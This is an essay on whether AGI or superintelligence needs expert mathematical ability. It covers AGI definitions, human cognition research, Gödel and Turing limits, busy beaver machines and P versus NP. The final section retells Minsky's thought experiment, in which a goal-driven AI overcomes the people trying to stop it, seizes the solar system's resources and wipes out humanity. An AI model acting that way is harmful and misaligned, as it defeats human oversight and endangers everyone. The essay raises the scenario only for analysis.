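The ARC-AGI tests grew out of Chollet's work and accordingly require no advanced mathematics. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment, where it must work out the goal without instructions. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, the organisation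 behind the test, warns that even a near-perfect score does not prove that a system is AGI.

The difference between the two scores shows how much a system's score can depend on its equipment. A reader of Todd's essay observes that human experts, too, can do far more mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and still more with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI together with its built-in tools and giving people the same tools. They admit that this approach is a little like concluding that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent.

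### Matching skilled people

Todd thinks it isn't very interesting if an AI can beat randomly selected people, since employers don't hire people at random. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) compares AI with skilled adults instead. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile. Each task has its own comparison group of people with the relevant skill, so an AI that was competent at proving new theorems would have to match the median person who proves them, which is a high standard. But a competent AGI doesn't have to be competent at every task, so it could be bad at proving theorems. The mathematical ability required depends largely on who chooses the tasks and how many of them are mathematical. At the top level, an AI would have to outperform all humans, including mathematicians,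 but that level is superintelligence.

Burnell and colleagues use a much lower standard in a later framework from the same company. They would test an AI on ten faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition, and compare it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They use "mathematical reasoning" to mean calculation, including basic arithmetic and algebra.

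They also list "knowledge discovery", the ability to come up with new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions, as a kind of problem solving. An AI could match the median adult at this without discovering a theorem, because the median adult has never discovered one. Even reaching the 99th percentile would hardly require it, because far fewer than one adult in a hundred is a research mathematician.

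OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Very little paid work consists of proving theorems, so an AI could meet this definition without proving any. It would still need a good deal of applied mathematics for jobs in engineering, finance and programming.

In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 吴 (2026) identifies three conditions in OpenAI's definition of AGI: a wide range of work, better performance than humans and a high degree of autonomy. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave open whether it is enough for a system to do well when prompted. Under OpenAI's definition it is not enough, because the system must also be highly autonomous. By that standard, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence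 of AGI than an unaided proof would be, because Levent Alpöge chose the direction.

Expert mathematical ability does not guarantee that a system meets OpenAI's definition either. GPT-6 Astra did well on FrontierMath but scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test that 吴 describes as closer to real office work.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Mathematical ability matters under this definition only if customers pay for it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this financial approach because a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

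Whether other definitions require expert mathematics can depend on a word or two. Todd quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, as requiring an AI to be at least as good as humans at "nearly all" the cognitive things they do. This leaves some room for an AI that cannot do research mathematics, but much less than Mollick's definition, which says "most".

Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, requires every major aspect of intelligence. A "human-capable AGI" can do everything that people can do with their intelligence, and may be far better than people at some of it. This requires research mathematics if "people" includes mathematicians, but much less if it means people in general. Bennett's own definition of AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to be able to learn whatever mathematics its science needed,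 though many scientists never prove a theorem.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets the weakest requirement because he treats generality as separate from the level of ability. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived when machines mastered language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. The first large language models would therefore qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues gave even GPT-4, a later model, no marks for geometry or calculus, so by Agüera y Arcas's definition an AGI needs hardly any mathematics.

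### Lists of tests for forecasters

Forecasters need a definition of AGI that lets someone decide on a given day whether it has arrived. Two long-running questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, therefore define general AI by a short list of tests that a single system must pass.

The easier question, about "weakly general" AI, requires a system to reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions exam, working from images of the exam pages. The other tests involve conversation, ambiguous pronouns and an old video game.

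The harder question has no separate mathematics exam. One of its tests is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including college mathematics and abstract algebra, and the system must answer at least 75% correctly in every subject. It must also solve programming problems, assemble a model car and avoid being identified as a machine during a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it.

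A system has to pass every test, so one that falls short in mathematics fails, however good it is at everything else. But the required level is modest, and far exceeding it gives a system no advantage. The models that won olympiad medals in 2025 could already do much harder mathematics than either question requires.

Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and, according to the AGI Society, would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. A system could reach eight even if it failed the task of translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

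### Hassabis's general relativity test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets a stricter standard. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he defined AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In an interview covered by heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he stressed the point: "And I mean all." Some humans can prove new theorems, so his definition, read literally, requires expert mathematics.

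Expert mathematical ability is far from sufficient for AGI by Hassabis's standard. He says AI should produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own, as well as solve equations and existing conjectures. He also wants it to produce the equivalent of a Picasso or a Mozart. The great proofs of 2026 would not meet this standard, because people had posed the questions.

As a test, Hassabis proposes training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can independently arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The theory describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, so Einstein needed a mathematics of curved spaces. Bernhard Riemann had laid its foundations in the 1850s, and other mathematicians had worked out the techniques by about 1900. Einstein did not know this mathematics well and began to learn it in 1912 with help from his friend Marcel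 Grossmann, a mathematician.

An AI that repeated Einstein's achievement would therefore have to recognise which advanced mathematics it needed and master it, but it might not have to prove any important new theorems. It would also have a head start on the physics, because it could read the idea Einstein had already published that, within a small region, gravity has the same effects as acceleration.

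Hassabis says that a system that could do this would be an AGI. But it might discover general relativity and still be unable to manage a building project or follow a film, and so pass the test without meeting his definition. The test is reliable only if such a discovery requires general intelligence, and people once assumed that grandmaster-level chess did too. A failure would also be hard to interpret. The text that survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what developers now use to train a model, so the AI might fail because it had too little to learn from.

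In the table below, "required" means that a system cannot be an AGI without expert mathematical ability. "Implied" means that the definition does not mention this ability, but a system that met the definition would probably have it. "Irrelevant" means that a system can qualify without it.

| Definition | Mathematics it demands | Expert mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | School-contest problems, undergraduate probability and multivariable calculus | Irrelevant |
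| Legg and Hutter | None in particular, though proving theorems adds to the score | Implied only at the highest scores |
| Chollet | The ability to learn it about as efficiently as a person | Irrelevant |
| Levels of AGI ("competent") | The median skilled adult's level, with exceptions allowed | Irrelevant |
| Burnell and colleagues | The level of adults with a secondary education | Irrelevant |
| OpenAI's charter | Enough for most paid work | Irrelevant |
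| Hinton | The human level, unless it is one of the few exceptions | Implied |
| Mollick | Expert level, with exceptions allowed | Irrelevant |
| Goertzel | At least the human level | Required if "people" includes mathematicians |
| Bennett | The ability to learn what a scientist needs | Irrelevant in most sciences |
| Agüera y Arcas | Hardly any | Irrelevant |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | The 75th percentile on a university entrance exam | Irrelevant |
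| Metaculus, general AI | Multiple-choice questions at undergraduate level | Irrelevant |
| Hassabis | Everything that humans can do | Required |

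## Can a mind be generally intelligent without being an expert mathematician?

The simplest argument that an AGI need not be an expert mathematician starts from ordinary people:

1. Ordinary adults are generally intelligent.
2. Almost none of them are expert mathematicians.
3. So a mind can be generally intelligent without expert mathematical ability.
4. A machine is an AGI if it is as generally intelligent as an ordinary adult.
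5. So a machine can be an AGI without expert mathematical ability.

Mathematicians are rare. Agustín-Aquino (2026) estimated the size of a database of mathematicians by trying 500 random identification numbers. Of these, 343 belonged to someone, which implies that the database lists about 620,000 mathematicians. Even if all of them were alive and still proving theorems, they would make up only about one person in 13,000.

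The claim that ordinary adults are generally intelligent is more controversial. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran points out that Chen and colleagues assume it in their *Nature* article and set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) come close to that view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as success at many goals in many environments, but they think there is no single correct way to weigh the goals and environments against each other. People do badly in many cases. For example, we can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and most of our plans would fail in the deep sea.

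If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, there is no exact amount of mathematics that a general intelligence must know. But anyone who thinks expert mathematics is necessary would still have to defend a standard of general intelligence that only one person in 13,000 meets.

The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. Perhaps every practical way of building a generally intelligent machine would also make it an expert mathematician. Mathematical expertise would then always come with AGI, even though it isn't part of what makes a system an AGI. Studies of people can't rule this out, but they can show how far humans can have one ability without the other.

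### Mathematical and general ability in people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a general factor, or *g*, which accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests. *g* strongly predicts success in school mathematics. *Intelligence and educational achievement*, by Deary, Strand and colleagues, compared the *g* of more than 70,000 English children at age 11 with their national exam results at 16. Differences in *g* accounted for 58.6% of the variation in mathematics results, compared with 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design.

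The figure for mathematics corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, which is very high for psychology but still allows many exceptions. Among children with the same *g*, the standard deviation of mathematics results would still be almost two-thirds of that for all the children.

Some of the remaining differences may come from abilities specific to mathematics. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) combined 47,231 correlations from the manuals of 122 sets of standardized tests. In its model, someone one standard deviation higher in *g* would score about 0.4 standard deviations higher in fluency at basic mathematics and 0.6 higher in mathematical knowledge. Number sense, such as seeing that five apples are more than three, had about twice as much effect on mathematical problem solving as the general ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. But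 few of the tests measured number sense, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

There is also some evidence that general ability helps people learn mathematics more than mathematics improves general ability. In *A Cross-Lagged Panel Analysis of Psychometric Intelligence and Achievement*, Watkins and Styck (2017) examined 337 students tested twice, almost three years apart. Students with a higher *g* in the first test tended to do better at mathematics in the second, with an effect of 0.39. The effect of earlier mathematics on later *g* was 0.23, which was not statistically significant. But an estimate of 0.23 is not negligible, and the students were all candidates for special education, so they may not be typical.

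Dyscalculia is a clearer example of general intelligence without strong mathematical ability. The usual definition, given in *Developmental Dyscalculia in Relation to Individual Differences in Mathematical Abilities*, is significant difficulty in learning mathematics that does not result from low IQ, sensory impairment or lack of schooling. Estimates of its prevalence vary widely but average about 5–6%, according to *Gender differences in developmental dyscalculia depend on diagnostic criteria*. Someone with dyscalculia might speak four languages and run a successful business. They would not get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but few people would deny that they are generally intelligent. If they are, general intelligence in humans doesn't strictly require even school mathematics, let alone research mathematics.

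### Mathematics in the brain

Brain scans give some idea of what mathematicians have that other people lack. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 non-mathematicians of equal academic standing while they judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. Some statements were mathematical, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant," and the rest were about history and nature.

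The mathematicians were right about 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of those about history and nature. The comparison group did about as well on history and nature, at 64%, but got only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would give 33%. The mathematicians therefore had an extra ability but no general advantage over equally educated people, at least on these questions. This supports the argument only modestly, because questions about history and nature test knowledge more than general intelligence.

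When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, they used areas of the brain that barely overlapped with those for language and general knowledge. These areas were more active during easy mathematical questions than during difficult questions about other subjects, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The same areas also respond to numerals and simple arithmetic. But they overlap with a network used for many kinds of demanding tasks, so the result doesn't show that mathematicians have a separate brain system for mathematics.

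Brain damage can also do the opposite and take away other abilities while leaving mathematics. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with severe aphasia, a language disorder, after large injuries to the left side of the brain. One had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills. The men heard or read sentences like "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man. They did no better than chance.

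Yet they could understand the structure of a calculation. For example, 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right will get 24. On 64 problems with brackets, the men got between 43 and 52 right, and none made this mistake more than four times. Each also solved 19 out of 20 ordinary subtraction problems.

*Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a similar pattern in a form of dementia that destroys people's knowledge of what words and things mean. Some patients keep much of their ability with numbers, but others lose it.

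These cases suggest that mathematical skill isn't a reliable sign that the rest of a mind is intact. But arithmetic is very different from research mathematics, and Varley and colleagues' patients had learned it before they lost their grammar. The cases show that people can keep arithmetic after losing grammar, but not whether someone could learn mathematics without language.

### The claim that AGI already exists

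Chen and colleagues use a similar comparison with ordinary people to argue that AGI has already arrived. They use an informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. As Johnson explains, they look for strong performance in many fields, including mathematics, but do not require perfection, mastery of every field or humanlike thinking.

Chen and colleagues then consider three levels of increasingly demanding evidence. The first is adequate conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They believed that the leading language models had reached the first two levels by February 2026. They do not require the third, because few humans reach it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis belongs to the third level, if to any, so by their standard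 the leading models qualified as AGI nine months before Claude helped to find such a proof.

Daniel Story objects on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the requirement of a body as biased towards humans. Like Goertzel's definition, theirs is ambiguous about mathematics, since "a human" could mean a typical adult or anyone at all. On either reading, a system could qualify without being able to do research mathematics, because the definition includes the word "almost".

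Other critics think the models lack something more basic. Will Conner suggests that a general intelligence must be able to transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when someone asked it a question. Conner thinks this argument is far too hasty.

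Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a related complaint about judgment. In one study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts in cases where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that general intelligence would presumably bring strong results on benchmarks. This is more plausible for tests that an ordinary person could pass, but it can't be true of every benchmark, because most adults would score close to zero on FrontierMath.

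Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that we must explain both what intelligence is and how we could tell that a machine has it. The blog post *Turing cycles* doubts that there is a neat account of what intelligence is, and describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so that current AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman strengths with surprising failures, and deny that such failures alone would show a lack of general intelligence. On this view, a machine that was hopeless at mathematics could still be generally intelligent if it did well enough at other things.

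Conner and Quattrociocchi et al. find that current AI lacks adaptability, independent goals and good judgment, which ordinary adults have. They can therefore reject the claim that AGI has arrived and still accept that it doesn't require expert mathematics.

### Ignorance and inability

Ordinary adults may be a misleading example, because most have never tried to learn advanced mathematics. If they are generally intelligent partly because they could learn it, a machine that could never learn it would lack something they have.

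This objection fits Chollet's view of intelligence as the ability to learn. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argues that enough training data can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason.

Most people may start with much the same brain networks for learning mathematics as mathematicians do. In *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026) followed children from preschool into the first years of elementary school. They found that the brain's network for mathematics was already in place before school began, and that lessons refined it. Amalric and Dehaene found that professional mathematicians also use brain areas that other people use for simple numbers.

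This doesn't mean that most people could reach research level. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari says it is unclear whether learning arithmetic prepares the brain for higher mathematics or whether becoming an expert changes how the brain does arithmetic. He suggests teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians to find out. Many students already study mathematics at university for years without becoming researchers, and that doesn't make them less generally intelligent.

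The objection therefore shows only that an AGI must be able to learn new mathematics about as well as an ordinary adult can. We don't know whether ordinary adults can become expert mathematicians, so the objection doesn't show that an AGI must be able to become one.

Lack of training is a less plausible explanation for a language model's failure at mathematics than for a person's, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, including a lot of mathematics. A model that still couldn't solve a quadratic equation after this training would probably be bad at learning. Failing to prove new theorems would be much weaker evidence of this, because most people who read the same mathematics would fail too.

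The answer also depends on how quickly an AGI would have to learn. Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi replies on Daily Nous that the difference between a baby and a language model is far larger, since a baby learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the data. Chen and colleagues are right that the two players are equally good at chess, but if both took up mathematics, the one who learned chess faster would be more likely to do well.

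### Longer study and many copies

An AI could make up for slow learning by studying for longer. A person who studies full-time for ten years puts in about 20,000 hours. An AI that never slept could do the same in a little over two years, and a thousand copies could together do it in less than a day. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours, equivalent to about 440 years of full-time work by one person. An AGI that started with an ordinary adult's mathematics might therefore become an expert within weeks.

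This might not work as well as the arithmetic suggests. Copies save time only if they can share what they learn, and students have to learn much of mathematics in order. The system would also need to remember its lessons, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no marks for that ability. More hours also don't guarantee better ideas, because if one copy can't see how to prove a theorem, a thousand identical copies may get stuck in the same place.

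Even if it did work, expert mathematics would be a likely consequence of AGI rather than a requirement, because the system would already be an AGI before it acquired the ability. An AGI with enough time, computing power and memory will probably become an expert mathematician. If a supposed AGI had all of these and studied hard but never got beyond school algebra, that would be a good reason to doubt that it was an AGI.

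### One adult or all of humanity

Comparing an AI with one adult leaves out most of what people achieve together. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* treats this collective capacity as the foundation of human intelligence. An AI that had to match humanity as a whole would need to do research mathematics, as it would under Hassabis's definition of AGI.

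If one person in 13,000 is a mathematician, a random group of a thousand people has only about a 7% chance of including one. A machine would therefore usually not need to prove new theorems to match everything such a group can do. Research mathematics becomes necessary only when the group is very large or its members are chosen for their expertise.

Expert mathematics is strictly necessary for a system that must match all of humanity, but so is every other rare skill, from composing operas to deciphering dead languages, and no human has them all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a machine that first reaches the level of a single human and only later matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity. In Bostrom's account, the next stage is "strong superintelligence". Matching all of humanity therefore requires much more than most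 people mean by AGI.

Such a system also would not need mathematical ability in every part. Few people are mathematicians, and a group of AI systems could divide its work in the same way. OpenAI's agents cooperated on the Navier–Stokes problem, contrary to the University of Western Australia article's claim that AI systems do not cooperate. A group of AIs that matched humanity would need some expert mathematicians, but the rest could be as bad at mathematics as most people are.

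## Must a superintelligence be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems?

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave an early definition of what people now call superintelligence. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good pointed out that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. The same argument works for mathematics:

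1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Proving new theorems is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at proving new theorems.

Nick Bostrom's definition, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is slightly weaker because it covers only "virtually all" domains of interest. Even if mathematics were an exception, it probably wouldn't remain one for long. People have already built machines that do mathematics, so a system much better than people at designing machines could build one too. Expert mathematical ability is therefore necessary for superintelligence, strictly under Good's definition and almost certainly under Bostrom's. Both definitions also cover asking good questions and building theories, which AI had not mastered by late 2026.

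Neither definition implies that a superintelligence could solve any particular open problem. Both compare a machine with people, and no person has solved an open problem, so a machine could far surpass every mathematician and still fail to solve one. A superintelligence should be able to solve any problem that human mathematicians would eventually have solved without it, and probably much sooner. But some problems may be too hard for any mind, and we usually can't tell in advance which ones.

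### What nobody can prove

Mathematicians usually work from a short list of assumptions about sets, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no such list can be complete. If a program can list the axioms, and they are consistent and cover basic arithmetic, there are statements about whole numbers that nobody can prove or refute from them.

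bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a short argument of this kind. Imagine a program M that lists everything that follows from the axioms, and stops if it ever reaches the statement F. F is the statement "M never stops". (A standard trick lets programmers write a program that refers to itself in this way.) Suppose F is false. Then M stops, so it has found a proof of F. But if the axioms prove only true statements, F must be true, which is a contradiction. So F is true, and M never finds a proof of it because there isn't one.

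This argument establishes that F is true, but only by assuming that the axioms prove nothing false. Nobody can prove that assumption from the axioms. A person or a machine can accept it anyway, so neither has an advantage.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved a related limit on computers. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that uses H to predict whether D itself will stop, and then does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D. A superintelligence that runs on a computer is also a program, so there must be some program for which it gives a wrong answer or never gives one. It could still be right about every program that anyone cares about.

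A statement is independent of a set of axioms if nobody can prove or refute it from them. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel showed that the usual axioms cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. A superintelligence could not prove or refute it from those axioms either. But it could discover that a problem is independent, as Gödel and Cohen did, and many mathematicians would count that as solving it.

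### A machine with 215 states

Independence can also affect a question about a very simple machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols, here 0 and 1, on an endless tape. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a rule specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, or that it stops. A machine with 215 states therefore needs only 430 short rules, which would fit on a few pages.

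According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, on 21 October 2026 Vladimir Reshetnikov found a 215-state Turing machine that the usual axioms of mathematics can prove neither to stop nor to run forever. It was the smallest such machine known by the end of that month. It goes through every possible proof from the axioms and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1, which would mean that the axioms contradict themselves. If they are consistent, the machine runs forever. But a proof from the axioms that it runs forever would also prove that they are consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

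Most mathematicians would bet that the machine never stops, because no one has found a contradiction in a century of work. A superintelligence could make the same bet, perhaps for better reasons. It could also add a stronger axiom that implies the answer, but then it would have to decide whether to trust that axiom, and the new list of axioms would not settle whether some other machine stops.

The first machine of this kind, which Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built in 2016, had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest known had 432. The record then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. People used ChatGPT to help find two of these machines and Claude to formalize the last three. AI is therefore helping mathematicians locate a limit that also applies to AI. The limit may be much lower, since Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough. Mathematicians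 have determined whether each machine with up to five states halts.

The number of states does not determine how hard a machine is to understand. Aaronson's *Three announcements* describes a 744-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is now a theorem, so we know that this larger machine runs forever. A smaller machine can also be easier to understand. theHigherGeometer (2026) relays news of a 192-state machine, found with GPT-6 Astra, that stops only if there is a contradiction in New Foundations, a different set of axioms. It does not break the record, because the usual axioms prove that New Foundations is consistent.

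The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state Turing machine can take before stopping. It has a definite value for every n, but Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that people can prove only finitely many of these values from any fixed set of axioms. A superintelligence that kept to those axioms would have the same limit.

### Proofs that are too long

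Other true statements have proofs, but ones too long for anyone to write down. Consider the statement "This statement has no proof from the usual axioms with fewer than 10^100 symbols." If it were false, it would have such a proof, and the axioms would prove something false. So if the axioms prove only true statements, it is true and has no proof that short. It does have a longer proof, because there are only finitely many shorter candidates and a proof could show that each one fails. But the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, too few to write out a proof of that length.

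The two sentences that showed the statement to be true are a much shorter argument. They assume that the axioms prove only true statements, which the axioms themselves cannot prove. A superintelligence might similarly avoid some enormous proofs by finding better assumptions.

No program can take any statement and calculate a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. If a program could, another could check every possible proof up to that length and find out whether the statement was provable. It follows from Turing's work that no program can determine this for every statement. Some short statements must therefore have extremely long shortest proofs, and a famous open problem could be one of them.

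### A system that must always answer

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system that has to answer every question will fail at even simple arithmetic. Its main example is choosing how long to give each of two treatments so that a patient receives a total dose of 1 in the shortest possible time. If one treatment delivers 1/10 per second and the other 1/2, the patient should have only the faster one, for two seconds.

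The same rate can appear in a question as "1/2", as "0.5" or as a program that prints the digits 0.5000… forever. Bastounis and colleagues use "consistent reasoning" to mean answering a question correctly however it is worded. They prove that if each problem has one fixed wording, some program can answer every problem correctly. But a program that always gives an answer, whatever the wording, will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. The result is paradoxical because trying to handle every wording causes errors on problems that a narrower program gets right.

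Suppose that both rates start with 0.5000 and that every further digit the AI reads is also 0. If the rates are exactly equal, any way of dividing the two seconds is correct. If one is larger at a later digit, the patient should have only that treatment. The AI can never be sure that they are equal, but it must answer eventually. Someone with a copy of its code can therefore trap it by writing a question in which the program that prints the digits also runs the AI, waits for its answer and then makes the other treatment slightly faster. Turing's program D defeats H in much the same way. If the trap is written in the programming language MATLAB, the question need be only about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own code.

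Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably detect these mistakes, even if it uses randomness and only has to be right more than half the time on every question. They conclude that an AGI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers, which is true only if being sure means having a guarantee for every possible question. The theorem does not prevent a system from correctly answering 99.9% of the questions people actually ask. In the medical example, the mistake would be harmless because the two treatments would take almost exactly the same time.

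The solution is to let the system say "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues show that for these problems there is a program that runs for a set number of minutes and then returns either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem that has a single correct answer. If the two rates are equal, it always returns "I don't know", because it can never confirm that they are equal.

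They argue that the paradox applies to any AGI, because an AGI would be a computer program, would understand basic arithmetic and could not refuse a question for being too long. All of this would also be true of a superintelligence, so it would sometimes have to either give a wrong answer or admit that it didn't know.

### Failing to settle P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution to a problem can always find one quickly too. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. The question was still open in late November 2026. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP≠VNP, a related statement about calculating with polynomials,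 within about four hours of each other.

An AI's inability to solve P versus NP would show that it isn't superintelligent only if every superintelligence could solve the problem. The problem might be independent of the usual axioms, or its shortest proof might be too long for anyone to find. Nobody has proved or ruled out either possibility.

The P versus NP problem also bears on how hard it is to find proofs. A computer can quickly check a formal proof, as it can a completed Sudoku, but finding one may take much longer. If P equals NP and someone finds a fast enough method, a machine could quickly find any reasonably short proof. If P does not equal NP, no method can quickly find all such proofs, and a proof that P≠NP might be among those that are hard to find.

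A machine might also fail because it is trying to prove something false. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that P does not equal NP. His confidence fell from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger statement that most experts had believed, then rose by a point after the proof that VP≠VNP. A fair test would ask a machine to prove or disprove the statement.

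Failure is still some evidence against superintelligence, and it is stronger evidence the more likely a superintelligence would be to succeed. Suppose you are 50% confident that a machine is superintelligent, and you think a superintelligence would have a 60% chance of settling P versus NP within a year, while any lesser machine would have a 5% chance. If the machine tries for a year and fails, your confidence should fall to about 30%. Now suppose human mathematicians found a proof in the same year, without help from AI. A superintelligence should almost certainly have found one too. If you put its chance at 99%, the machine's failure should reduce your confidence from 50% to about 1%.

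Experts disagree about how close a proof of P≠NP is. Varun Kanade, a researcher at Oxford whom 张 cites, says that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof was not far off. If Kanade is right, a machine's failure to find a proof is weaker evidence about its ability than it would be if a proof were close.

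The best evidence would come from many problems that people have solved but whose solutions the machine has never seen. If it kept failing at these with plenty of time and computing power, it would not be superintelligent under Good's definition. Failure at one open problem is much harder to interpret, because a solution may not exist. When Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, nobody knew whether a proof existed. The November proof ruled out that explanation for the failure.

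The lack of a published proof doesn't show that a machine has failed to find one. Basu and Sabin report that Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back important results in cryptography. A company might also withhold a proof that P equals NP, because a practical method based on it could break widely used encryption.

### Solving a famous problem without being superintelligent

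Conversely, something that solves such a problem need not be superintelligent, since people solve famous problems too. Grigori Perelman, for example, proved the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize Problem solved before 2026.

In principle, solving these problems doesn't require intelligence. A short program could list every possible string of symbols and check each one until it found a valid proof, which it eventually would if one existed. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters, so the program would never finish in practice. Finding a hard proof in a reasonable time therefore requires a method much better than blind search, but that method might work only in mathematics.

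Solving a problem is better evidence of superhuman ability when many capable people have tried and failed. Researchers had regarded VP≠VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, and an internal version of Claude proved it, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean. This is good evidence that AI can surpass people at proving theorems in this area. But proving theorems is only one intellectual activity, and Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass people at all of them.

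### Minsky's machine

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine whose only goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. In a version on the AI Alignment Forum, *riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity in the process. It does this because it needs more computing power for its goal and its designers gave it no other goal that would make it stop, not because it wishes to harm anyone.

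People usually tell this story as a warning about goals, but it also depends on the machine having many abilities. The machine has to realise that more computers would help, make long-term plans, obtain materials and factories, and overcome the people who try to stop it. Being good at mathematics does not guarantee any of these abilities. A program that could only search for proofs might run forever on the computers it already had. Minsky's machine is therefore close to a superintelligence from the start, even though it has not yet solved its problem.

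Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis without taking over the world, which the story also assumes might be easier than finding a proof. If the hypothesis had been independent of the axioms the machine was using, the machine could not have found a proof even if it had used the whole planet for computers.

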